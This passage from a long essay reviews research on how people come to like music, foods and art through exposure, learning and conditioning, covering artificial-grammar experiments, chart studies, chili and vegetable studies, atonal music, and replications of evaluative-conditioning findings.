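In *New Music System Reveals Spectral Contribution to Statistical Learning*, Loui describes how the group turned this scale into a grammar. Four chords follow one another in a fixed order. After each note, a melody can repeat it, move to another note of the same chord, or move to a note of the next chord. Each melody has eight notes and lasts four seconds.

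In one pair of experiments, people heard either 15 melodies 27 times each or 10 melodies 40 times each. Both groups heard about 400 playings in total, but the first group heard more variety. The researchers then tested whether people recognized the melodies they had heard, whether they could pick out new melodies that followed the same grammar, and which melodies they preferred.

Loui, Wessel and Hudson Kam (2010) made the contrast much greater. The experiment files in *Bohlen-Pierce scale artificial grammar learning experiment* (Loui, 2013) have the labels "Pure5" and "Pure400", which are consistent with five melodies repeated many times and 400 melodies heard once each.

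| Different melodies | Times people heard each | Did they learn the rules? | Did they come to like anything more? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Many | No | Yes, the melodies they had heard |
| 10 | 40 | No | Yes, the melodies they had heard |
| 15 | 27 | Yes | No |
| 400 | 1 | Yes | No |

Liking did not spread to new melodies in any of the four conditions, although a producer would want it to. People who heard a variety of melodies learned the rules but did not come to like other melodies that followed them. Repetition increased liking only for the particular melodies people heard, and it did not teach them rules that would apply to others.

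I would not put much weight on the exact boundary. Liking probably doesn't stop abruptly between 10 melodies and 15, and a difference that is significant in one experiment but not in another may be no difference at all. Other research does support the claim that variety matters for learning. Neil and Higham's *Repeated Exposure to Exemplars Does Not Enhance Implicit Learning* found that repeating examples did not help people learn a rule about words. But Sauvé, Satkunarajah and Zendel's *Tracking the emergence of a pitch hierarchy using an artificial grammar* found that 30 minutes of varied melodies was not enough for listeners to learn two new Bohlen-Pierce grammars.

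The experiments with familiar and strange characters suggest that familiarity may explain why liking spread for Gordon and Holyoak's letter strings but not for these melodies. Everyone has known the letters X and R since childhood, while the notes of the Bohlen-Pierce scale are strange to almost everybody. A new pop song is more like the letter strings because its sounds are already familiar to its audience, so the Bohlen-Pierce experiments may underestimate how much liking spreads within an established style. Madison and Schiölde's finding that people like music in styles they know would fit this, although those people had chosen what to listen to.

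### Expectations about a piece and about a style

Hearing five melodies repeatedly builds expectations about those pieces (veridical expectations), while hearing 400 different melodies builds expectations about the style (schematic expectations). If fulfilled expectations are pleasant, both kinds should increase liking. Kathios, Sachs and colleagues ran nine studies with 1,185 participants to try to find out how much each kind contributes (*Generating New Musical Preferences From Multilevel Mapping of Predictions to Reward*, 2024).

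Researchers composed 20-second clarinet melodies in the Bohlen-Pierce scale. In the first four studies, 667 Americans heard some of the melodies up to 16 times while listening for wobbling notes. They then rated two versions of every melody, the original and one whose ending broke the rules of the musical grammar. On a standardized scale, the effect of repetition was 0.04 on liking and 0.33 on familiarity. People also preferred the original endings by 0.10.

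That preference is hard to interpret, because the original endings followed the rules and were also the ones people had heard. In the sixth study, 163 listeners heard the rule-breaking versions during the exposure phase instead. They preferred the rule-breaking endings by 0.05, so having heard an ending mattered more to them than whether it followed the rules.

A rough calculation can separate the effect of style from that of having heard an ending before. Suppose having heard an ending adds V to the preference for it, and following the rules adds S. The two effects worked together in the first study, so V + S = 0.11, and against each other in the sixth, so V − S = 0.05. This gives V = 0.08 and S = 0.03. The estimate for style is small and could easily be zero, since the difference between the two studies fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07). It would also include any appeal the rule-following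 endings had from the start.

The calculation assumes that listeners in both studies learned the rules equally well, but those who heard wrong endings had less chance to learn them. The cleanest test would compare how much people like the rule-following and rule-breaking versions of a melody they have never heard in either form. Kathios and colleagues included two such melodies in most of their studies, but had too few ratings of them to test this separately.

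A study of 156 people in China produced much the same results for exposure and endings. This makes it less likely that the American listeners were simply applying habits from Western music.

### Slightly unusual works

Experiments that vary predictability more finely suggest that people tend to prefer moderately predictable music to the most predictable. In *The association between liking, learning and creativity in music*, participants trained on melodies from an artificial grammar and then rated short excerpts that ended on more or less probable notes. They found notes of intermediate probability the most pleasant. More creative participants showed this preference, while less creative ones preferred the most probable notes. *Predictive processes shape individual musical preferences*, which used choices between melodies in two large samples, also found an inverted-U relationship between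 predictability and preference.

This seems to conflict with the grid experiment, where people liked the exact prototype at least as much as anything near it. But a grid doesn't unfold over time, so it can't set up an expectation and then break it. The participants had also seen the grids for only a few minutes in total.

Sales and airplay suggest a similar preference for slightly unusual works. Askin and Mauskapf (2017) studied nearly 27,000 songs that had appeared since 1958 on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart. They used software measurements of features such as tempo, energy and danceability to calculate how similar each song was to others recently on the chart. The songs that climbed highest tended to be a little different from their contemporaries, while very typical and very unusual songs did less well. Askin and Mauskapf call this optimal differentiation.

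Nunes, Ordanini and Valsesia (2015) used the same chart to study a simpler formula, repetition in the lyrics. They found that songs with more repetitive lyrics were more likely to have reached number one than to have stayed in the lowest places, and attributed this to processing fluency. A song that repeats its chorus six times gives the listener six exposures to it per play. But the study looked at repetition within songs, so it doesn't show that hearing one repetitive song makes people like the next.

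### Why charts cannot show that exposure caused the liking

Music charts don't record who heard which songs, so researchers can't use them to compare people who heard a formula often with similar people who heard it less. Chart studies compare songs instead, and the songs differ in many ways besides their resemblance to earlier hits.

Tastes may come before exposure, as with Zajonc's vegetables. If listeners have always liked a certain beat, new hits will resemble old ones even if nobody's taste has changed. Record companies also copy what has sold and promote the copies heavily. Songwriters have an obvious reason to repeat a good chorus, so its quality could explain both the repetition in the lyrics and the song's success.

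The chart also leaves out every song that failed to reach it, and this alone can create patterns. Suppose listeners don't care how typical a song is, and a song enters the chart when its quality and promotion add up to 10 points. Record companies give typical songs 6 points of promotion and unusual ones 3. A typical song needs a quality of only 4 to get in, while an unusual one needs 7. The unusual songs on the chart will be better on average, and if promotion matters less after that, they will climb higher. Anyone who studied only the chart would conclude that listeners like a bit of novelty. This could explain why very typical songs do worse, but not why very unusual ones do too.

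Even if listeners do favor slightly unusual songs, familiarity with the formula might not be the reason. Such a song may stand out from the songs played around it on the radio, which would help it under Mrkva and Van Boven's salience theory. That advantage would last only until others copied its sound.

### How far does liking spread, and does boredom spread with it?

In laboratory experiments, people also come to like things that closely resemble what they have seen, but the effect weakens as the resemblance decreases. In the grid experiment, people preferred the more frequent prototype and its closest variations to the equivalent patterns from the less frequent one, but they showed no such preference among less similar variations. Newell and Bright's results suggest that changing surface features can prevent the effect even when the underlying rules are identical. A producer who wants to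 benefit from earlier works may therefore have to copy their sound as well as their structure.

Boredom might spread in the same way, so that the close copies that gain most from a hit would also suffer most when people tired of it. On Berlyne's theory, the more people are exposed to a prototype, the more likely they should be to tire of it and prefer a slight variation. When Gordon and Holyoak looked for this effect, they instead found that the preference for a prototype over its distortions was stronger for the prototype people had seen more often. They did not consider this a complete test, since they used only one kind of pattern and at most 40 presentations.

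*Predictions and the brain* (Hansen, Dietz and Vuust, 2017) proposes that surprises in music can be pleasant, but only to a listener who knows enough to have firm expectations. At first, she doesn't know what to expect, so little surprises her. As she learns the style, her expectations become firmer and departures from them stand out more. Once she knows the piece by heart, few surprises remain. On this theory, enjoyment depends on both the number of surprises and how much each one stands out, so it rises with familiarity and then falls.

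On this account, listeners should get bored mostly with a particular piece rather than with its style. A new song in the same style has new surprises, and a listener who knows the style can already notice them, so she might enjoy the song from the first hearing even if she is sick of the last one. But if the songs are so alike that knowing one means knowing the next, the new song will have few surprises and should bore her almost at once. The theory doesn't specify how alike they would have to be.

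Direct evidence is scarce. People who heard ten melodies in the Bohlen-Pierce scale 40 times each still preferred them to new ones, so they hadn't tired of them enough for boredom to spread to others like them. Kathios and colleagues found that liking rose and then fell only among the third of listeners who get the least pleasure from music. The closest result comes from Schoeller and colleagues, whose viewers had fewer chills with each new video, but those videos shared no formula beyond being moving.

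An experiment could settle whether boredom with one song spreads to similar songs. It would play people a song until their ratings fell, then measure their liking for new songs that shared its chord pattern, its instruments, both or neither. A second group would rate the same new songs without hearing the first one. If the first group liked the close copies less than the second group did, boredom would have spread. The experimenter would need to repeat the test a week or so later, in case the boredom was only temporary.

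## How are difficult and lasting tastes acquired?

Many people dislike coffee, blue cheese or Schoenberg's string quartets at first, or can't make sense of them, and some of those people later love them for life. This is an acquired taste. The mere-exposure effect usually involves things that people feel roughly neutral about at first and can take in easily, such as strings of letters. It usually appears within a single session, and researchers rarely check whether it lasts.

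Repetition alone seems a poor explanation for acquired tastes, because it increases liking less when people dislike something at first. People also tend to avoid what they dislike, so something has to keep them trying it. That may be a parent, a group of friends, curiosity, or a wish to be the kind of person who likes such things.

### Vegetables

Food provides the best-controlled evidence, because researchers can pick a food that a child dislikes, count the tastes and weigh what the child eats. *Eating Veggies Is Fun!* describes a trial in which children aged four to six rated six vegetables. Each child then tasted a small piece of their fourth favorite, which was usually mildly disliked, at each of 12 sessions over three weeks. Some received a sticker for tasting it, some praise and some nothing.

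*Eating for Pleasure or Profit*, the trial's report, found that liking rose more in all three groups than in a control group that had no tasting sessions. The gain in liking lasted at least three months, but by then the increase in how much the children ate was no longer statistically significant among those who had received no reward.

Stronger dislikes can change too, at least in babies. *How Infants and Young Children Learn About Food* summarizes a German study of 49 infants, about seven months old, who received a vegetable they disliked and one they liked on alternate days. After eight servings of the disliked vegetable, they ate about as much of it as of the liked one. By nine months, 63% of the disliked vegetables had become liked. The infants might have eaten more anyway as they got used to solid food, but that doesn't easily explain why the disliked vegetable caught up.

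Children usually need to taste a new food eight to ten times before they accept it, according to *Developing Healthy Food Preferences in Preschool Children*, and parents often stop sooner because they mistake a grimace for a lasting dislike. Adults may make the same mistake when they give up on a composer after two pieces.

Repeated tasting has limits. Six of the seven papers on preschool children in *A Systematic Review of Methods for Increasing Vegetable Consumption in Early Childhood* found good evidence that it works. In the seventh, it worked for cauliflower but not for Brussels sprouts, which are more bitter. *To Taste or Not to Taste* describes a preschool program that added extra fruit and vegetables to the menu for eight months. Children became more willing to try three of the nine foods, but they didn't like any of the vegetables more than children elsewhere did. Serving a vegetable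 doesn't ensure that children eat it. Children can also get bored. In *A Food-Based Science, Technology, Engineering, Arts, and Mathematics Learning Program*, liking for four vegetables fell over ten months of activities, and teachers thought the children were tired of them.

Parents often try to help a child like a food sooner by adding something the child already likes, which psychologists call flavor learning, but this may not be necessary. *Increasing vegetable intakes* describes an experiment in which toddlers had ten servings of a vegetable puree that was plain, sweetened or enriched with extra calories. The plain and sweetened versions worked equally well, and children still ate more of the vegetable six months later. The high-calorie version had no effect. But *A method to "gamify" exposure to vegetable flavor* cites an experiment in which children came to like a vegetable more if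 they had tasted it with glucose, even when it was no longer sweet.

### Learning to like a burn

Chili is a harder case because it causes pain. Capsaicin, the compound that makes it spicy, activates the same receptors in the mouth as heat. In *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans*, Rozin and Schiller (1980) studied how people come to enjoy chili anyway. According to *Spicy Personality*, they tested and interviewed 57 people in the United States and 63 in a Mexican village, and gave 265 Mexican children a short preference test. The villagers ate chili about three times a day, and their children got used to it gradually.

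Rozin and Schiller found that people who liked chili still found it irritating and enjoyed the irritation itself. They found only weak support for the idea that people come to like chili because they stop feeling the burn. Mexicans needed a higher concentration than Americans to detect it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Scientific American's *On Capsaicin* adds that Frito-Lay once tried selling Mexicans corn chips with chili flavor but no burn, and the product failed.

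Later evidence gives numbing a larger role. *Chili pepper preference development and its impact on dietary intake* (Siebert, Lee and Prescott, 2022) describes an experiment with 32 people in which regular chili eaters rated the burn of capsaicin at 5.8 on average and people who didn't eat chili rated it at 15.0. But people who felt less burn to begin with may have been readier to eat chili, so this doesn't show that numbing causes the liking. In another experiment, 12 people in Britain ate a spicy meal once a week for five weeks and came to find it more pleasant. Those who felt more burn tended to like the meal more, the opposite of what we would expect if numbing caused the liking, but the evidence is weak because the experiment was so small.

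Rozin and Schiller concluded that gradually adding more chili to food seems to be enough to make people like it, though evidence from animals makes this doubtful. Dogs and pigs in rural Mexico eat spicy leftovers every day, but Rozin found that they don't come to prefer them. People eat chili in company, with food they are hungry for, and they know it won't hurt them. Rozin and Schiller suggested that any of these could contribute to the liking. They compared eating chili to riding a roller coaster, where part of the fun is that the body reacts to a danger the rider knows isn't real.

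The influence of other people also explains why people persist long enough for their liking to change. Rozin told WNYC's *How Do We Grow To Like The Foods We Once Hated?* that liking chili probably depends on how much other people have pressed or taught someone to eat it. It also depends partly on genes. In a Finnish twin study that Siebert and colleagues include, genetic differences accounted for 18% to 58% of the variation in how much people liked the burn.

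### Atonal music

Atonal music has no home key, so no note sounds like a natural place to stop. Arnold Schoenberg and his followers developed it in the early twentieth century, and many listeners still find it unpleasant. *Atonal Music* used software to compare 50 atonal piano excerpts with 50 older, tonal ones. The atonal excerpts scored much lower for clarity of key (0.5 against 0.8) and beat (0.2 against 0.4), so listeners have little to help them guess what comes next.

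The review suggests that a listener could come to enjoy this music by learning to predict it. At first nearly everything surprises her, so another surprise means little, but a rare correct guess is a sign that she is beginning to understand. This reverses the usual account of familiar styles, in which listeners enjoy departures from what they expect. The review offers little direct evidence for this hypothesis. One study it cites did show that the music has patterns to learn, since a computer model trained on pieces written by Schoenberg's methods predicted his music better than a model trained on tonal pieces.

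Repetition within a piece can help a newcomer enjoy it. Touizrar, Knoll and Siedenburg (2021), in *Repetition and Aesthetic Judgment in Post-tonal Music for Large Ensemble and Orchestra*, describe an earlier experiment in which researchers inserted extra repeats into recordings of pieces by Luciano Berio and Elliott Carter, with no regard for artistic sense. Listeners new to such music enjoyed the altered versions more and didn't realize that the amount of repetition had changed.

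Touizrar and colleagues' own experiment suggests that this help is limited. They played 60 people the openings of 14 pieces and asked them to press a button whenever something seemed to repeat. Listeners heard more repetition in pieces written after 1970 than in works from the 1950s and 1960s by composers such as Stockhausen and Boulez, but they liked both groups less than Tchaikovsky and Grieg. How much repetition people heard was largely unrelated to how much they liked the music.

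People with more musical training liked the Stockhausen group better. They may have learned to follow it, or people with unusual tastes may be more likely to study music for years.

Hearing a whole piece again doesn't always help, as Chmiel and Schubert found with their extreme piece. The review of atonal music also emphasizes what happens before the music starts. A concert hall or program note presents the noise as art, which might make people more willing to tolerate confusion and look for a structure. The review proposes testing this by giving some listeners information about a piece beforehand, and predicts that this will improve ratings of atonal music more than ratings of tonal music.

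### Finding a meaning

In *Uncertainty as a Gateway to Beauty*, Duan, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked 519 people in China without art training to rate eight Western paintings before and after one of four tasks. One group wrote down what each painting might mean or what story it told. Another read a short expert interpretation. A third saw each painting nine times for one second, as in a classic exposure experiment. The control group typed their opinions on an unrelated topic with each painting in view.

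On a seven-point scale, liking rose about 1.0 point more among people who made up a meaning for the painting than among those who saw it nine times, and 0.5 points more than among those who read an expert's interpretation. Repeated viewing raised liking no more than the control task did.

The people who wrote had up to three minutes with each painting, while those in the exposure group had nine seconds. Time alone can't explain the result, because the control group also had up to three minutes, though they spent it thinking about something else. A bigger worry is that everyone rated the same paintings twice in one session. Someone who has just written a paragraph about a painting may feel expected to give it a higher rating, or may not want to admit the effort was wasted. The experiment also didn't test whether the liking lasted.

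Duan and colleagues think finding meaning in a painting makes people like it more because it reduces uncertainty. Their data suggest this explanation is incomplete. For paintings that were easy to understand, writing down a meaning reduced uncertainty no more than the other tasks did, yet its advantage in liking did not differ reliably between easy and difficult paintings. People may enjoy thinking hard about a picture even when it is easy to understand.

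In a second experiment, 239 students either guessed what the artist intended or wrote about their own memories and associations. Guessing the artist's intention raised liking more for paintings of low or moderate uncertainty, but for the most uncertain ones, personal associations raised it by about a point more. If the same is true of music, a newcomer to Boulez might enjoy his work more by following her own associations than by trying to guess what he intended.

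### The age at which people hear a song

Acquired tastes can last for decades, and some researchers think that people acquire them most easily when young. In *Some Exploratory Findings on the Development of Musical Tastes*, Holbrook and Schindler (1989) had 108 people rate 28 hit songs from 1932 to 1986. They compared the ratings with song-specific age, which is the person's age when the song was a hit. Liking rose with song-specific age to a peak at about 23.5, then fell. This curve accounted for about 71% of the variation in average ratings (*R* = 0.84) but only 21% of the variation in individual ratings (*R* = 0.46).

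Later studies have usually found a peak, but at different ages. Hemming's 2013 German replication of Holbrook and Schindler's study found it at age 17.4, according to FORRT's online atlas of replications. In *Farewell to Holbrook & Schindler's (1989) "Song-Specific Age"?*, Kopiez, Weigang and colleagues (2021) tested 162 people and found a weak peak at 14.2, but at 22.6 among those over 50. They doubt that song-specific age explains much about what people like.

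The estimated peak age also depends on the curve used. In a 2019 survey of 1,036 American adults, a simple quadratic curve put the peak at age 10, a more flexible curve put it at 17.6, and a method using two straight lines put it at 16.8. When researchers applied the two-line method to each person separately, only 13% showed a statistically reliable peak. Hits from people's teenage years may therefore keep an advantage in later life on average, even if most individuals show no clear pattern.

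Even a reliable peak could have causes other than a special sensitivity to music in the young brain. Holbrook and Schindler also suggested that peer pressure could produce it. Teenagers may listen more, or associate songs with first loves and first jobs. People may also first hear a song years after its release. *Why do we enjoy listening to music?* reports that adults were on average 21 when their favorite songs came out, 26 when they first heard them and 32 when they played them most. Young adults also tend to like the hits of their parents' youth, which they presumably heard at home.

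Childhood listening raises the same problem of cause and effect. *Past experiences with classical music predict a taste for sophisticated genres* (Petrova, 2026) describes two surveys by Valnea Žauhar and her colleagues in Croatia. In one, 151 students aged 15 to 18 rated short, obscure clips of "sophisticated" music, a category that includes classical, jazz and opera. Students with more past experience of classical music liked the clips more, and formal music lessons no longer predicted liking once the researchers accounted for that experience. In the other, 286 music-school pupils aged 8 to 14 showed a similar pattern for a Dvořák symphony.

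Neither survey shows that playing classical music to children gives them a taste for it. Children who like classical music choose to hear more of it, and some have parents who passed on both their records and their liking for the music. The questionnaire also included questions about how much the children enjoyed classical music and whether it gave them goosebumps. Because these questions partly measured liking, it is unsurprising that the answers predicted how much the children liked other classical music.

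### Is the dislike acquired too?

The dislike of dissonance, the rough sound of notes whose frequencies don't form simple ratios, may be partly learned. Discussions of difficult music often assume that this dislike is natural and that people must learn to overcome it. *Atonal Music* cites studies in which newborns preferred to listen to consonant, or smoother, combinations of notes, but Plantinga and Trehub (2014) found no such preference in six-month-olds. After three minutes of either kind of music, the six-month-olds listened longer to the kind they had just heard.

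McDermott and colleagues (2016) tested the Tsimane', a people of the Bolivian Amazon who have had little contact with Western music. The Tsimane' rated consonant and dissonant chords as equally pleasant, although they could hear the difference and disliked some other rough sounds. Bolivians who lived in towns and cities preferred consonance, but less strongly than Americans did. These groups differ in many ways besides the music they have heard, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of exposure. Still, the results make it hard to argue that a preference for consonant chords is simply part of human hearing. An American who learns to love Schoenberg's dissonant music may also be unlearning an acquired preference for consonance.

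### Better skills or different preferences?

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) that a person can come to listen to more and more music without any change in her underlying preferences. In their account, what she wants is not hours of music but the appreciation she gets from them, which depends on her skill as a listener:

M = f(t, S)

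Here M is music appreciation, t is the time she spends listening now, and S is the skill she has built up through past listening and education. They called this skill consumption capital. She always values a unit of M the same amount compared with other things.

Suppose a beginner gets 1 unit of enjoyment from an hour of atonal music and 2 from an hour of television. After 100 hours of listening, she has enough skill to get 3 units from an hour of the same music. By choosing music over television, she loses 1 unit an hour for the first 100 hours and gains 1 an hour after that, so she has made up the loss after 200 hours. A 20-year-old has more time to make up the loss than a 70-year-old. Stigler and Becker's account could therefore explain why people take up difficult music when young, without assuming a sensitive period in the brain.

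The opposing view is that the listener's tastes themselves change. Evidence from chili seems to support this view. People who like chili still feel the burn, but the sensation that once made them spit the food out is now a reason to eat it. Stigler and Becker could reply that these people have learned that the burn is harmless, which is a kind of skill. But if any change in liking counts as evidence of hidden skill, no observation could count against their theory.

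To avoid this, researchers should measure the skill by something other than liking, such as memory for the music or accuracy in predicting the next note. The experiments with the Bohlen-Pierce scale fit poorly with Stigler and Becker's theory, because the listeners who learned the rules were not the ones whose liking rose. But the experiments were short, and years of listening may build a different kind of skill.

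The disagreement affects how we judge whether a change in taste is good for someone. If her preferences stay fixed, she can measure her life before and after on the same scale, and more enjoyment is better. If her preferences change, the result may be better by her old preferences and worse by her new ones, or the reverse.

### When is an acquired taste an improvement?

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume proposed relying on good judges, who perceive fine details, have practice, have compared many works, and are free of prejudice. He illustrated the perception of fine details with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap.

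John Stuart Mill proposed a similar test for pleasures in *Utilitarianism* (1861). If nearly everyone who knows two pleasures well prefers one of them, that one is better. He knew that some people who once loved poetry later settle for cruder pleasures, but he argued that the capacity for higher feelings dies easily without use, so these people were no longer fit to judge. This may be true, but it lets Mill dismiss anyone who has known both kinds of pleasure and comes to prefer the one he considers lower.

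Experienced judges are also a selected group. Suppose 100 people try atonal music, 80 hate it and leave, and 20 stay and come to love it. A poll of experienced listeners will then be unanimous, although most people who tried the music disliked it. The 20 who stayed have also heard it hundreds of times. If exposure increases liking regardless of quality, their praise may reflect their listening history more than the music itself. Cutting's classroom experiment makes this a serious worry for experts on painting, who have seen the famous works far more often than most people have.

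In another experiment that Touizrar and colleagues describe, researchers joined 20-second pieces of piano music by different composers without regard to key, tempo or theme. With repeated hearings, listeners liked these patchworks more and found them more cohesive, while ratings of intact excerpts fell. A listener who comes to hear how a difficult piece fits together may have discovered its structure, but people can evidently have much the same experience with music that was put together without one.

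In *Acquired Taste* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Melchionne distinguishes tastes that people discover they have from those they set out to acquire. He thinks setting out to acquire a taste leaves room for self-deception. Someone who wants to like opera, perhaps because she admires people who do, keeps going until she believes she enjoys it. Melchionne compares this to adaptive preference formation, in which people adjust what they want to suit their circumstances. He still considers acquired taste an important part of developing one's taste as a whole, because it gets people past their first reactions. But a person who relies on it too much may lose track of what she actually likes.

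Experienced judges may still be right. Research on consonance suggests that beginners' tastes also come from exposure, so beginners aren't neutral judges either. The question is whether exposure taught the experienced judges to notice something. Hume's wine tasters had learned to do so, which anyone could confirm by looking in the barrel. A lover of Webern, one of Schoenberg's pupils, could be tested by asking her to pick out a wrong note or tell a real piece from a shuffled one. If she succeeded, that would show she hears more than a beginner does, but not that the extra detail is worth hearing.

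Other tests concern the person more than the work. A listener's taste is less likely to be self-deception if it lasts after the friends who encouraged it have gone, and if she would still endorse it after learning how she acquired it. It also matters what she has lost. If she loves Webern and still enjoys the pop songs she grew up with, she has gained a pleasure and lost only the time it took to acquire. If she can no longer stand those songs, her earlier self might reasonably have chosen not to acquire the new taste, and her present satisfaction can't show whether that choice would have been a mistake.

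## Can liking be conditioned by association or reward?

People often acquire a difficult taste in pleasant circumstances. Children may get stickers with their vegetables, and newcomers to opera may go with friends who love it. These pleasures can affect people in two ways that are easy to confuse. In evaluative conditioning, people come to like a neutral thing more because it appears with something they already like. In reinforcement, people repeat an action more often because a reward follows it.

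Conditioning changes how much someone likes a thing. A listener may come to like a song more because it played all through a good holiday, even if she never chose to play it. Reinforcement changes how often someone does something. For example, she may open a music app more often because it usually finds her something good, without having any particular feelings about the app.

### Pairing one thing with another

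Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluative conditioning in humans*, combined 214 studies of conditioning and found an average effect (*d*) of 0.52, almost the same as the average Bornstein found for mere exposure. About 70% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies, so the average is a poor guide to any one procedure.

The effect was larger when people knew which items had been paired and when they could consciously see the pleasant or unpleasant item. It was smaller when the neutral item had since appeared repeatedly without the other. A song that people come to love through a film may therefore lose some of its appeal as they keep hearing it in supermarkets, although the repetition could also make them like it more.

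### Music and pens

*The Effects of Music in Advertising on Choice Behavior* (Gorn, 1982) is the best-known test of conditioning with music. Gorn showed students slides of a light blue or beige pen while they heard either a song from *Grease* or Indian classical music, which most of them disliked. Afterwards they chose a pen to keep. Students who had heard the *Grease* song were almost three times as likely to pick the advertised color, which suggested that a single pairing was enough to condition a preference.

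Kellaris and Cox, in *The Effects of Background Music in Advertising*, suspected that the students in Gorn's study had guessed what the experimenter wanted. Gorn had told them the study was about music for a pen commercial, and they had to walk to one side of the room or the other depending on which color of pen they chose. In the new experiment, 299 students saw a yellow pen while hearing either Mozart or a piece by Milhaud that they strongly disliked. They then took a yellow or white pen from a mixed box and used it to fill out a questionnaire. The yellow and white pens had different inks, so the questionnaires showed which pen each student had taken.

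Of the students who heard Mozart, 56% chose the advertised pen, compared with 59% of those who heard Milhaud. In another experiment, with 171 students, the researchers used the Beatles' "Twist and Shout" and a raga by Ravi Shankar, and the shares were 56% and 54%. Across both experiments, 56% chose the advertised pen after liked music and 57% after disliked music, with a margin of error of about nine points on the difference. These results rule out an effect near the size of Gorn's, but not one of a few points.

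Kellaris and Cox also described Gorn's procedure to 136 other students without playing music or showing slides. The students imagined the experience and then picked a real pen. Of those who imagined pleasant music, 64% chose the "advertised" color, compared with 36% of those who imagined unpleasant music. People can evidently produce Gorn's result just by doing what they think is expected of them.

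This doesn't prove that Gorn's own students did so. Half of the students in the Beatles experiment followed his procedure exactly, with real music, and should have felt the same pressure. Their choices differed by only about five points, but 88 students were too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Later studies suggest a weak effect at most. Pitt and Abratt (1988), in *Music in Advertisements for Unmentionable Products*, tried the method with products people find embarrassing and failed to influence their choices. Vermeulen and Beukeboom (2016) tested people individually, so that nobody could copy a neighbor, and found that a single pairing could affect choice, but less than Gorn had reported, according to *What kinds of online video advertising music do people like*. The entry on Gorn in the FORRT atlas of replications adds that the effect appeared for products people choose without much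 thought and disappeared for more important ones. It also lists three earlier studies by Vermeulen and colleagues that found no effect overall. Choosing the next song is more like choosing a free pen than a car, so the weak positive result may be the relevant one for music.

None of this shows that conditioning works without people noticing. Gorn's students knew the study was about music, and a pen shown on a screen while a song plays is hard to miss. The weak effect in Vermeulen and Beukeboom's study could also have come entirely from people who noticed the pairing.

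### Does the person have to notice the pairing?

Researchers most often cite Olson and Fazio's 2001 surveillance task as evidence for conditioning without awareness. Participants play a security guard and press a key whenever a target creature appears in a stream of pictures and words. Among the items they can ignore, one unfamiliar Pokémon character always appears beside something pleasant and another beside something unpleasant. Later, participants say which pictures they prefer and whether they noticed a pattern.

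Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, repeated this with 1,478 people in 12 laboratories. Each Pokémon appeared 20 times with its pleasant or unpleasant partners. The researchers had planned four ways to decide who had noticed the pairings. The table gives effects as *g*, which is nearly the same as *d* in samples this large.

| Who counted as having noticed | People who had not noticed | Effect among them | Effect among those who had noticed |
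| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who described both pairings correctly | 1,340 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| People who mentioned any systematic pairing | 1,007 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| People who said yes when asked if there were such pairings | 755 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| People who also knew which Pokémon was which | 1,060 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

Among people who had not noticed the pairings, only the 0.12 in the first row was statistically significant. That row uses Olson and Fazio's original test of awareness, so in a narrow sense their result replicated. But the test is lenient, because someone who noticed one of the two pairings still counted as unaware.

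*Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task* (Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed the data and found 333 such partly aware people. Among the 665 people who did not count as aware on any of the four tests, the effect was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.10.

The tests of awareness were unreliable. Nearly half the participants gave inconsistent results, counting as aware on a strict test but unaware on an easier one. On one test, the share who had noticed ranged from 15% to 74% across laboratories. People may also notice a pairing but forget it by the time researchers ask.

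The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a participant comes to like a Pokémon without noticing why. When asked which one appeared with pleasant pictures, she may choose it because she likes it. She then counts as aware, and removing people like her pushes the remaining effect towards zero. The reanalysis therefore doesn't rule out unnoticed conditioning, but any such effect in this task is probably very small.

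Conditioning seems to depend more on attention than mere exposure does. Szpunar and colleagues' distracted listeners came to like tone sequences they couldn't reliably recognize, and they only had to hear the tones. Conditioning requires a person to connect two things, which may be harder to do while busy with something else.

### Can conditioned liking spread to a formula?

A producer would want conditioned liking to extend to new works, as liking that comes from exposure to a structure sometimes does without any reward. Jurchiș, Costea and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluative conditioning of artificial grammars*, tested this with letter strings built on two hidden sets of rules, or grammars. Their 217 participants saw strings from one grammar paired with pleasant pictures and strings from the other paired with unpleasant ones. When they then rated new strings, they preferred those from the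 grammar paired with pleasant pictures, even on trials where they reported no relevant conscious knowledge.

Amd (2021), in *Valence generalization across non-recurring structures*, objected that the new strings used the same letters as the old ones. Each pair had also stayed on the screen for more than seven seconds, long enough for people to decide that they liked strings with an X without learning any rule. In Amd's first experiment, 108 students saw strings paired with happy or angry faces, and many later said they had relied on particular recurring symbols.

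Amd's second experiment, with 140 participants, changed the alphabet between the two phases. People who had seen English letters with the faces rated strings in Phoenician script, and vice versa. Conditioned liking still carried over to the new script. For the Phoenician strings, this happened whether or not people said they had used a strategy, though a single question at the end of a session is a rough measure of what they knew.

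This result is more encouraging for producers than Newell and Bright's, in which liking from exposure alone disappeared when the symbols changed. It suggests that liking from a pleasant association might persist when the instruments change, even though liking from familiarity would not. But two experiments with letters and faces are weak evidence for this, and patterns such as a doubled symbol would have remained after the change of alphabet.

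Liking can also spread among members of a named category. *Generalization Effects in Evaluative Conditioning* (Glaser and Kuchenbrandt, 2017) reports four experiments that paired members of invented groups with pleasant or unpleasant things. Participants' attitudes changed towards the group as a whole and towards members they had never seen, more so when they were aware of the pairing. A genre label or an artist's name might work the same way, by linking a new song to ones listeners have enjoyed.

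### Reward prediction error

Theories of reinforcement usually start from the difference between the reward a person gets and the reward she expected, which is the reward prediction error:

error = reward − expected reward

Suppose a listener is trying a new music app, where a good song is worth 8 points to her and a bad one is worth 0. She starts by expecting 0 points. After each song, she adjusts her expectation by a fraction of the error, in this case half the difference between what she expected and what she got.

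| Visit | Error if every song is good | New expectation | Error if only songs 1 and 4 are good | New expectation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +8 | 4 | +8 | 4 |
| 2 | +4 | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| 3 | +2 | 7 | −2 | 1 |
| 4 | +1 | 7.5 | +7 | 4.5 |

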